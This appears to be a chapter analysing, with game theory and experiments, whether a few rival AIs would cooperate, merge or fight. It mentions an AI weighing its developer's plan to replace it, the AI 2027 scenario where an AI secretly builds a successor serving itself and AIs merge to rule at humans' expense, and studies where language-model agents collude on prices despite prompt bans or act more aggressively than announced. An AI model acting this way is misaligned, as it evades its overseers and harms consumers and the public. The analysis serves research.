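Slow detection also helps the cheat. If the others need k periods to notice and respond, the cheat collects 1 in each of those periods, worth (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint then requires

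δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The table gives the lowest discount factor that can sustain cooperation.

| Number of rivals | Response after 1 period | After 2 | After 5 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

AIs that react quickly could cooperate without being very patient. Suppose every AI values a payoff a year from now half as much as the same payoff today. If they need a year to respond to cheating, at most two AIs can sustain cooperation. If they need a week, the discount factor for one period rises to about 0.987, and up to 75 can.

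Unequal shares make cooperation harder, because the rival with the smallest share gains the most from breaking the agreement and loses the least if cooperation ends. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep cooperating. If three AIs divide the array's output 40, 35 and 25 percent, the weakest needs 0.75, compared with 0.67 under an equal split. The two stronger AIs might therefore benefit from giving it a larger share than its strength suggests.

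Cooperation is also worth less if it might end soon. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms have less to lose from a price war if new competitors are likely to arrive and compete away the profits. If three AIs have a discount factor of 0.8, the deal over the array fails once the chance of such an arrival exceeds one in six per period, since 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that expects its developer to replace it with a successor whose goals it doesn't share.

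The rivals must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A threat to return to ordinary competition is credible because each player would then be doing the best it can against the others. Harsher punishments can deter more cheating but may hurt the punishers too. Ivaldi and colleagues mention shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly against one targeted company. AIs might similarly cut a cheater off from trade or computing power while continuing to cooperate with one another.

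### When a single betrayal is decisive

The argument fails if an AI can eliminate its victims by cheating once, because nobody is left to punish it. In the solar array example, an AI that destroyed all its rivals would get 1 in every period instead of 1/N. No discount factor makes restraint worthwhile in that case, because a more patient AI gives more weight to its future monopoly as well as to future cooperation.

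The result is less stark if the betrayal might fail. Suppose the cheat takes one period's output and then has a chance p of having eliminated everyone else. If it succeeds, it gets 1 in every later period, and if not, it gets nothing. Cheating is worth 1 + pδ/(1 − δ), so restraint requires

δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)/(1 − p).

With three AIs and a 20% chance (p) that a first strike is decisive, the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Once p reaches one third, no amount of patience is enough. With N AIs, cooperation requires p to be below 1/N. Cooperation without enforcement therefore depends on the defences and threats of retaliation described earlier, which keep p low.

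A third rival helps deter an attack only if it is willing to punish the attacker. If A eliminates C, B could punish A by fighting over the array, but both would do better by splitting the output equally. B would then get 1/2, more than the 1/3 it had when C was alive. If A expects B to forgive it for this reason, the threat of punishment does little to protect C.

### Fights that nobody started

The thresholds above assume that everyone eventually learns who cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see only the market price. A low price could mean that some firm secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

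In equilibrium, nobody cheats, and the firms can work this out, so they know that a low price must have come from weak demand. They still have to start a price war, because if they ignored low prices, each would produce more and blame weak demand. In an example from Green and Porter, a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks. On average there is one a year, so the firms spend about a fifth of their time in price wars though none of them cheats. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

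Rival AIs would face the same problem if they agreed to limit their weapons but could observe only something loosely related, such as electricity use. To see how accurate their monitoring must be, return to the solar array. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a period when nobody cheats, q the chance of one when somebody does, and K the number of periods of fighting after an alarm, during which nobody gets anything. While the deal is in force, it is worth

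V = (1/N) / (1 − δ + fδ(1 − δᴷ))

to each AI. An alarm costs each AI δ(1 − δᴷ)V, and cheating makes one more likely by q − f. For restraint, this expected cost must be at least the immediate gain of 1 − 1/N, which simplifies to

(q − Nf) × δ(1 − δᴷ) ≥ (N − 1)(1 − δ).

So no punishment, however long, will deter cheating unless cheating makes an alarm more than N times as likely. Suppose there are three AIs, δ is 0.95, and cheating sets off an alarm 80% of the time.

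| Chance of a false alarm per period | Fighting needed after each alarm | Share of time spent fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 periods | 17% |
| 0.20 | 15 periods | 75% |
| 0.25 | No length is enough | – |

Better evidence about who is responsible can avoid most of this waste. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proved that the folk theorem still holds when monitoring is noisy if, for any two players, cheating by one leaves a different statistical pattern from cheating by the other. The group can then penalise the likely culprit and transfer what it loses to the others, whereas a general war hurts everyone. The chips described in the previous section, which could prove what they had been computing, might help show which AI had cheated.

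People seem to forgive less readily than the firms in Green and Porter's model. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that monitoring was a key factor in whether players in laboratory markets colluded, and that permanent price wars described their behaviour better than temporary ones. If the firms in the railway example never forgave, their cooperation would last only 40 weeks on average before a false alarm ended it permanently.

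More data does not always settle whether a rival is honest. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discusses cases where several models of another agent fit the evidence equally well. For example, an AI that has kept an agreement for ten years may be committed to peace or may be waiting until its attack is ready, and its behavior so far would be the same in either case.

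### Are four rivals too many?

The patience needed for cooperation rises only gradually with the number of rivals, from 0.75 for four to 0.83 for six. Some theory and much of the evidence on human behaviour suggest that cooperation drops more sharply. Selten (1973) derived a dividing line at five firms in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition*. In his model, each firm decides whether to join negotiations without knowing the others' decisions. Those that join can set binding limits on their output, and then every firm chooses how much to produce.

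| Number of firms | Chance that a cartel forms |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 6 | 1% |
| 10 or more | Below 0.01% |

A firm can benefit from a cartel without joining it. The firms' highest possible joint profit in the model is 1/4, so each of n firms in a complete cartel gets 1/(4n). A firm that stays out while the others restrict their output gets 1/16. With four firms, the two profits are equal. With five, a member gets 1/20, so each firm would rather be the outsider.

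Selten assumed that nobody could break an agreement, so his result is about how hard it is to get everyone to join. Even with perfect enforcement, an arms treaty among six AIs could fail for this reason if an AI that stayed out would be safer because of the others' restraint and could still build its own weapons. Selten acknowledged that the exact dividing line depends on the model's simple cost and demand formulas.

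Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001; journal version 2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran laboratory markets in which people played the role of firms, using the same design for groups of two, three, four and five. Each player chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs sometimes restricted output and kept prices high. Groups of three tended to produce the Nash equilibrium amount, and groups of four or five never colluded, typically producing that amount or more.

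This happened even though larger groups had more to gain from cooperating. In Selten's version of such a market, full cooperation raises each firm's profit by about 13% with two firms and by 56% with four. Part of the explanation may be that larger groups find it harder to settle on a common plan without talking. Ivaldi and colleagues call this idea intuitive but say economists have studied it little.

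Later experiments mostly agree. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Roux and Thöni replicated the difference between two and four firms in markets without punishment. Fonseca and colleagues found that players who couldn't communicate colluded more as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. In *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2007) found that the mergers the European Commission thought would lead to tacit collusion were largely in markets with two firms of similar size. This is evidence of what regulators believed rather than what firms did.

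These results are a weak guide to AIs, which could exchange detailed proposals and punish a particular cheater. The experiments with competing AI agents described later provide more direct evidence. The human results do show that players can fail to cooperate even when they have the opportunity and all of them would profit from it.

### Choosing among many possible agreements

The folk theorem guarantees so many equilibria that we can't use it to predict what the rivals will do. In the arming game, both AIs could stay disarmed and get 3 each. They could also agree to let A arm every fourth period while B stays disarmed. A would then average 3.25 and B 2.25. B would still get more than the 2 it gets when both are armed, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement if the discount factor is at least 0.9. The reverse arrangement, which favours B, is also an equilibrium.

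Clifton (2020) warns in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* that AIs trained separately may learn different equilibria. Suppose A has learned in training that it is entitled to arm every fourth period, perhaps because it contributes more to a joint project, while B has learned that any arming is a betrayal. When A arms in the fourth period, B arms in response. A sees this as a violation and stays armed, so both get 2 from then on. This could happen even if each AI cooperated perfectly with copies of itself during training.

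An AI could avoid this breakdown by accepting any reasonable agreement, but that would give its rival a reason to be stubborn. If both are flexible, they might settle on 3 each. If A insists on its favourite agreement and B gives way, A gets 3.25 and B gets 2.25, which is still more than the 2 that each gets if both refuse to compromise. Each AI therefore wants to be the one that refuses, but if both do, they fail to reach an agreement.

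Different beliefs can cause a similar failure. Suppose A threatens to do 100 units of damage unless B hands over 30. B should give in if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that A has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose A has committed itself and expects B to put the chance at 60%, but B puts it at 20%. B therefore refuses and A carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Clifton shows that this could not happen if both used the same probability and knew that they did. B would give in if the probability were above 30%, and if it were below 30%, A would know that the threat wouldn't work and would not commit itself to carrying it out.

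Clifton suggests that developers coordinate before deploying their AIs. They could agree on a definition of fairness, or at least on how their AIs will bargain and form beliefs in the most dangerous disputes. This would be easier before any developer knows which definition favours its own AI. Once the AIs are acting for themselves, they would have to settle these matters themselves, unless they can make the self-enforcing agreements discussed in the next section.

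Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation is a property of several interacting systems, so nobody can build it into just one. Developers usually train and test an AI in surroundings that don't respond strategically, but once it is in use, rivals adapt to it. In one of the paper's imagined examples, three reservation AIs make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Each AI does its job well, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't dine.

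One objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict how the others will adapt. Trivedi and colleagues reply that such an AI would have no data on situations that its own arrival creates, and that the others may change their plans because they expect to be predicted. In the dispute over arming, A might learn from better prediction that B will retaliate, but that wouldn't settle which of them should give way.

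Another objection is that competition will eliminate uncooperative AIs. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this can happen when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly, can punish one another, and have enough time before the damage accumulates. They think AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions, because interactions can be anonymous and developers can retrain a system or hide it behind another name. A few powerful AIs could probably recognise one another more easily than millions of small ones could, but a single successful attack could still leave no time for the benefits of a cooperative strategy to appear.

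The design of individual AIs still matters. An AI that forgives an occasional false alarm and accepts several fair agreements can cooperate with more kinds of rival than one that accepts only its own proposal. But whether that flexibility leads to peace or lets rivals exploit the AI depends on those rivals, so developers cannot find out by testing the AI alone.

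## Would AIs that can make binding deals remain separate?

An unbreakable promise would protect an AI even from a rival that could eliminate it with one betrayal. People come close to such promises with contracts, but contracts need a court to enforce them. AIs might not need a court, because they are software. An AI could show a rival the code that will make its decision. Two AIs could also build a third AI, inspect it, and give it control of their weapons or other resources.

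In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, an AI researcher, gives the example of a charity that publishes the code of the AI managing its donations. Others can read or run that code to find out how the charity will respond to them, which they couldn't do with a human director's brain.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that chooses the player's action after reading the other players' programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

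In the arming game from the start, each AI gets 3 if both disarm and 2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose both AIs submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, disarm. Otherwise, arm.*

The two programs are identical, so both AIs disarm and get 3. If A submits anything else, B's program arms, and A gets at most 2. B is in the same position, so mutual disarmament is an equilibrium even though the AIs play only once.

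This program always reaches an answer because it compares two fixed texts, but a rule that responds to the other side's final choice may not reach one. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, and no pair of prices can satisfy both promises.

Tennenholtz extended the idea to any number of players. If one player submits a different program, the others choose the actions that hold that player to its minmax payoff. Any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently are then possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its minmax payoff. This resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, except that the players don't need to be patient or meet again. But an AI strong enough to defeat all the others together has a very high minmax payoff, so their threat would not restrain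 it.

The exact-copy program is also brittle. Suppose B's program is "If the other program is different from this one, arm. Otherwise, disarm." It follows the same rule as A's, but the text is different, so both AIs arm. A single extra space would have the same effect. The AIs would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

Looser tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected. Exact tests, however, make it easy to exclude others. After entering a later tournament, Filan realised that he should have submitted two extra programs that cooperated only with his main one and defected against everyone else's. Two AIs in an oligopoly could likewise agree on an exact program text and leave out the third. As in Wagner's example, a binding agreement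 between two attackers would remove the distrust that had protected their victim.

### A program that doesn't need an exact copy

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does, however that program is written. With a small probability ε, it disarms immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does.

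Suppose both AIs use this program with ε at 0.05. A's program usually simulates B's, which usually simulates A's, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the program disarms without simulating anything, so the chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program disarms, and each program above it copies the choice of the one below, so both AIs disarm in reality.

An AI that always arms gains little from this. The program disarms against it 5% of the time, so it averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. His program copies the opponent's move in a simulation instead of its move in a previous round.

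Other researchers have designed programs that disarm only if they can prove that the opponent will disarm. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that Oesterheld's program and these proof-based ones cooperate with each other. Simulating a large neural network only requires running it, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the network's output.

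To run B's program, A would need a copy of it, which might reveal B's abilities and weaknesses. A neutral computer could run both programs, but then both AIs would have to trust it. The programs must also be unable to tell when they are being simulated. Otherwise, B's program could disarm in the simulation and arm in reality, and B would get nearly 4.

With three AIs, the simulations may never end. Each program has two others to simulate, so with ε at 0.05, every simulation starts an average of 1.9 more. The tenth level would contain about 600 simulations. A program could simulate just one rival, chosen at random, but then it might punish the wrong one. If B arms in A's simulation, B may have broken the deal, or it may be punishing C for arming in a simulation further down.

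Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds there are. Each program simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, checks who armed first, and then chooses. The number of rounds is finite, so the process ends. With the shared list, any number of players can reach any achievable payoffs that give each of them more than its minmax payoff. Without it, programs that work by simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that exact-copy programs can.

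### Tossing a coin that nobody controls

Some good deals require the players to coordinate a random choice. Kalai and colleagues give this example, in which at most one side can have the prize.

| | B fights | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If A and B randomise independently, sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. The highest equal payoff they can reach is 3.125, when each fights 62.5% of the time. If a fair coin decides which one fights and which gives way, each gets 5 on average.

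They can toss the coin without an outsider. Each submits a number between 0 and 1, and the commitment devices that will act for them add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the result is 0.3. They could agree that A takes the prize if the result is below 0.5. If either AI picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other submits, so neither can rig it.

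Each AI has to keep its choice secret until both have submitted one. Kalai and colleagues suggest a cryptographic way to do this for a simple coin toss. Each side publishes a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. The other side can't work out which, but the publisher can prove it later by revealing the factors. One side wins if both used the same number of primes, and the other wins if they didn't.

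Their commitment folk theorem states that for any two-player game, there is a set of devices that can produce every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least its minmax payoff. This includes pairs that need a joint lottery. Tennenholtz's programs could not produce all of these pairs. Using the devices is voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without committing to anything, so nobody has to force the AIs to take part. The same technique works for more than two players if those punishing a cheater can coordinate.

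Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this theorem doesn't predict which deal the AIs will make. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They probably wouldn't do so without talking first. The devices are also mathematical constructs, and the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could build them.

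### Dividing the total without a war

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy 30% of the total. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.42 and 0.72 is better for both. If they divide the 0.30 saved by avoiding war equally, A gets 0.57 and B gets 0.43.

They could also hold a lottery in which A has a 60% chance of winning everything and B has a 40% chance. This is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is again more than either would get from war. But it works only if the result is binding, because otherwise the loser would do better by fighting than by accepting nothing.

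Private information can prevent a deal even if both sides would keep it. If A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, it will demand at least 0.56 of the total. If B thinks its own chance is 0.65, it will demand at least 0.455. These demands add up to 1.015, so no split satisfies both. With these war losses, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to less than 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

A could correct B's estimate by revealing its hidden weapons, but then B would know where to strike. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions. A could, for instance, disclose its weapons only to a rival whose program will accept the settlement those weapons justify. The paper gives conditions under which such devices allow agents to cooperate fully without a mediator.

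The choice of device can convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places, and two people must both go there to dig it up. Each lives in one of the places and knows only whether the treasure is there. Without communication, they can find it at most two thirds of the time. Now suppose each can choose a "stubborn" device, which stays at home, or a "flexible" one, which goes to a stubborn partner's home. If both are flexible, the devices go to the third place. Each person chooses the stubborn device only if the treasure is at home, so they always find it. Rival AIs would have more reason than these two people to mislead each other.

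### Merging into one AI

Two AIs that can build a new one together may not need to keep trading and checking on each other. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the new company has to keep its employees working for its owners' goals.

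AIs could also avoid that cost by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and assets to it. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, which would end an oligopoly without a war.

Minds that cannot merge could instead modify themselves to share a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai suggested that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party.

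But a weighted average can be a bad compromise. Suppose A wants paper clips, B wants staples, and one unit of resources makes one of either. If the new AI gives paper clips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, it will make only paper clips, because it values a paper clip more than a staple. Merging would then be worth nothing to B, and war was worth 0.28, so B would refuse to merge. The result is less extreme if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the value of each product is the square root of the resources spent on it, the same weights put 69% of resources into paper clips and 31% into staples.

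Two months later, Dai described a similar problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). In his example, each AI scores 1 if at least 60% of the universe is turned into its favourite product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for example if a war destroyed too much of the universe. A merged AI that maximised the average of their scores would pursue whichever goal was easier, even if the difference was slight. The AI with the harder goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

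The AIs could avoid this problem with the joint coin toss. They would draw lots to choose one of the two goals, then build a successor that pursues only that goal. Each would have a 50% chance of success. If they fought instead, each would have at most a 40% chance, assuming a war between equals would leave both below 60% a fifth of the time.

Different beliefs can also block a merger. Dai imagined two AIs that find a locked safe. They value its contents at 3, and each guess at the combination costs a dollar that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess, so it expects 2.7 from trying it. But their guesses differ, and an AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess only a 45% chance. It would expect 1.35 from either guess and try neither, so both AIs would prefer to stay separate.

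### A treaty with its own enforcer

The AIs could also give only part of their resources to a new AI, to enforce a division of the rest. Suppose three AIs have 40, 35 and 25 units, and each hands over a quarter. The enforcer gets 25 units, and the others keep 30, 26.25 and 18.75. If the largest breaks the treaty, the enforcer and the other two can oppose it with 70 units. But if the two largest break it together, they win with 56.25 units against 43.75. To defeat any coalition, including all three AIs together, the enforcer needs more than half of all resources. It would then be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if all three AIs still existed and kept their own goals.

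The fictional scenario AI 2027 contains several deals of this kind. In one of its two endings, an American AI, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following its developer's rules. In 2029, the American and Chinese superintelligences use peace talks between their countries to reach a compromise of their own. The result is Consensus-1, an AI that inherits goals from both sides and rules the Earth, at the expense of humans. A comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes how Consensus-1 might enforce such a deal. It would stop one AI from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another from using more than 50%, and robotic police would respond to violations.

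In the other ending of AI 2027, the American AI is more capable and has more computing power. The United States gives the Chinese AI some resources in deep space in return for its cooperation now. This deal leaves two separate AIs. But the weaker AI cooperates first and receives much of its share of the resources later, so unless something binds the stronger side to the deal, the weaker AI faces the same commitment problem as a declining state.

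### Checking what a rival has promised

A published program is useful only if it will actually make the decision. In the arming game, suppose B shows A the exact-copy program, but A is not sure that B is running it. Let v be the chance that B is running it, and assume B will arm if it isn't. A gets 3v on average by submitting the same program and 2 by arming regardless, so A should submit the program only if v is above two thirds.

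Weapons that make betrayal more damaging raise this threshold. If A's payoff from being unarmed against an armed rival is −10 instead of 0, A gets 3v − 10(1 − v) from cooperating, and v must be above 12/13, or about 92%.

Today's AIs would be hard to check this way, because they consist mostly of learned numbers that nobody can read as instructions. In AI 2027, Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings, and Agent-5 consists largely of readable, though very long and obscure, code. Even perfectly readable code wouldn't prove what was controlling a particular weapon. The tamper-resistant chips that Aarne and Petrie propose could show what they had been running, but not what a rival was running on hidden chips.

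Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI while it was being built than to prove what code an existing one is running. Each side could watch every step of the construction, but would have to take an existing system's history on trust. The more capable side might still hide a flaw that the other couldn't find.

Joint construction also does not reveal resources that an AI has kept back. If A has 60 units and B has 40, and A secretly keeps 5, A still gets its full share of influence over the new AI's goals. B has the same incentive. The new AI would be in little immediate danger, since it would have 95 units against A's 5. Hidden resources are a greater threat to a treaty that leaves the AIs separate, because they can give one AI a secret majority, as in the earlier coalition example. AIs that worry about hidden resources may therefore prefer a complete merger to a balance of power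 between separate AIs.

### Races to commit first

Being able to make binding commitments can also cause a war. *The Commitment Races problem* warns that agents who choose actions for their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the same danger for AIs that can send out subagents bound to fixed instructions. Such subagents could help AIs cooperate, but they could also lock several AIs into incompatible demands.

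The bargaining example shows why each side would want to commit first. If A commits to fighting unless it gets 0.71, B's best response is to accept 0.29, which is slightly more than it would expect from war. If B commits first, it can demand 0.57 and leave A with 0.43. If neither commits, we assume they share the savings equally, as before.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0.42, 0.28 | 0.71, 0.29 |
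| A waits | 0.43, 0.57 | 0.57, 0.43 |

If A expects B to wait, it should commit. If it expects B to commit, it should wait, though waiting is only 0.01 better than committing. In two equilibria, one AI commits and the other gives in, and each AI prefers the one in which it commits. In a third, both choose at random. Each then commits about 93% of the time, so they go to war about 87% of the time.

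More modest demands would make war less likely, because each side would lose less by giving in and gain less by committing. If A demanded only 0.65 and B 0.51, each would commit about 53% of the time in the random equilibrium, and the chance of war would fall to about 28%.

An AI could also adopt a policy of sometimes refusing unfair demands. If B refuses A's demand for 0.71 half the time, A averages 0.565, slightly less than the 0.57 it would get by waiting, so it has no reason to make the demand. This works only if A learns of B's policy before it commits and the two roughly agree on what is fair. If A believes it deserves 0.71, B's policy leads to war half the time.

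Another proposed remedy is a compulsory delay. Each AI would announce its commitment, wait until the others had announced theirs, and then decide whether to make it binding. The AIs would then discover incompatible demands while they could still withdraw them. But they would need to accept this rule before any of them had bound itself, and the final decisions could start a new race.

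## How have AI agents behaved when a few of them compete?

The theories so far assume players that work out what is best for them. Researchers have also run experiments in which a few real AI agents set prices, command armies or negotiate alliances. Most of these agents are language models, AI systems that respond in text to written instructions, called a prompt.

### Do competing sellers keep prices high?

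In a typical pricing experiment, each agent sells a similar product and sets a price each period. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price is higher and maximises the sellers' total profit. Sellers that keep prices well above the competitive level may be cooperating, even if they never communicate.

In 2020, Calvano and three co-authors showed that two programs can keep prices high when they use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions pay best. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while and then returned to the high price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, point out that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them, so they tested language models, which need no extra training, in the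 same market.

Two copies of GPT-4 set prices as rival sellers for 300 periods, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The goal in both prompts was the highest long-run profit, and neither mentioned cooperation. The agents received all past prices and their own sales figures, but weren't told how demand depended on price or that the other seller was a computer. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. Under one, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. The other included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, which led to clearly lower prices.

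Each agent also wrote plans for its next move. Fish and colleagues restarted the runs at various early periods, about 3,000 times, and replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This suggests that expecting punishment helps keep prices up, as the theory of repeated games predicts. That expectation is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues later found that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

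In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers, their patience and what they could see. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and the prompt set how far ahead each agent should count its profits.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| 2 patient agents | 22% |
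| 1 patient, 1 short-sighted | 10% |
| 2 agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| 2 patient agents, one a larger model | 21% |
| 3 patient agents | 36% |
| 4 patient agents | 11% |
| 5 patient agents | 3% |

Patience and information affected the agents' behavior as the theory predicts. Groups of five agents never achieved lasting cooperation, and groups of four achieved it slowly and less reliably. Groups of three also took longer to settle than pairs, though their prices ended up higher.

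The rise from 22% to 36% doesn't necessarily mean that three agents cooperated better than two. More sellers push the competitive price down, which widens the gap between it and the monopoly price. In the market used in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 54% above it with four.

Lee tested 11 combinations of models in markets with four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The models were the cheapest versions from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers used the same model. Its last column shows how much of the extra profit available from perfect cooperation the sellers captured.

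| Model running all four sellers | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

The GPT agents failed because their prices never settled and drifted above even the monopoly level, where too many customers stopped buying.

All four models faced the same incentives. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge the monopoly price of 2.05 raises that period's profit from 0.20 to 0.34, and each rival's profit falls to 0.08. If a permanent price war followed, even the most profitable price cut would reduce the total discounted profit of a seller with a discount factor above about 0.56. Four patient sellers could therefore cooperate in theory, but whether they did depended on the model, so it is risky to infer a fixed limit of three or four players from the results for DeepSeek-R1.

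Mixing different models did not significantly change cooperation on average, but the particular mixture mattered. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in any market. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more cooperative than their members were in single-model markets, because Gemini started with the highest price and the others followed. Gemini gained less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. An AI that tolerates small violations may keep an agreement going while its rivals get most of the benefit.

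In a 2026 experiment that Lee describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop such cooperation. They used pairs of models from three companies, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Rival AIs would have the same difficulty limiting one another's behaviour if their treaty were only an instruction with no outside enforcement.

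Sellers can also cooperate by dividing a market between them. In an experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms could each sell two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Two AIs might similarly divide territory or industries.

Other agents have tried to drive competitors out of the market by selling very cheaply, a tactic called predatory pricing. *Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?* (Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nikandrova and Parekh (2025) in which language models did this even when tolerating the competitor would have been more profitable. Predatory pricing would reduce the number of rivals in an oligopoly, whereas high prices keep all the sellers in business.

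### What happens in a nuclear crisis?

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one, without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

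The games usually escalated. In 95% of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. Payne attributes the other two cases to accidents that made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse, although some of the paper's footnotes describe both as GPT-5.2's own choices. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, and no model ever chose one, even when losing.

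The models often didn't do what they had announced. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements a little under three quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude kept its word in 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its middle-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than announced. Its honesty about low-level actions was therefore a poor guide to what it would do at higher levels. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust to it.

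Nuclear threats and attacks usually failed to make the other side retreat. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including threats, for which the opponent's next move was known. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them, and after 18% of those that reached tactical use. This doesn't show that deterrence would fail among AIs, because every game began in a crisis and the results reveal little about how often the fear of retaliation would prevent one. Making an opponent give up something it has already taken is also usually harder than discouraging it from taking it.

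Deadlines had a striking effect. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

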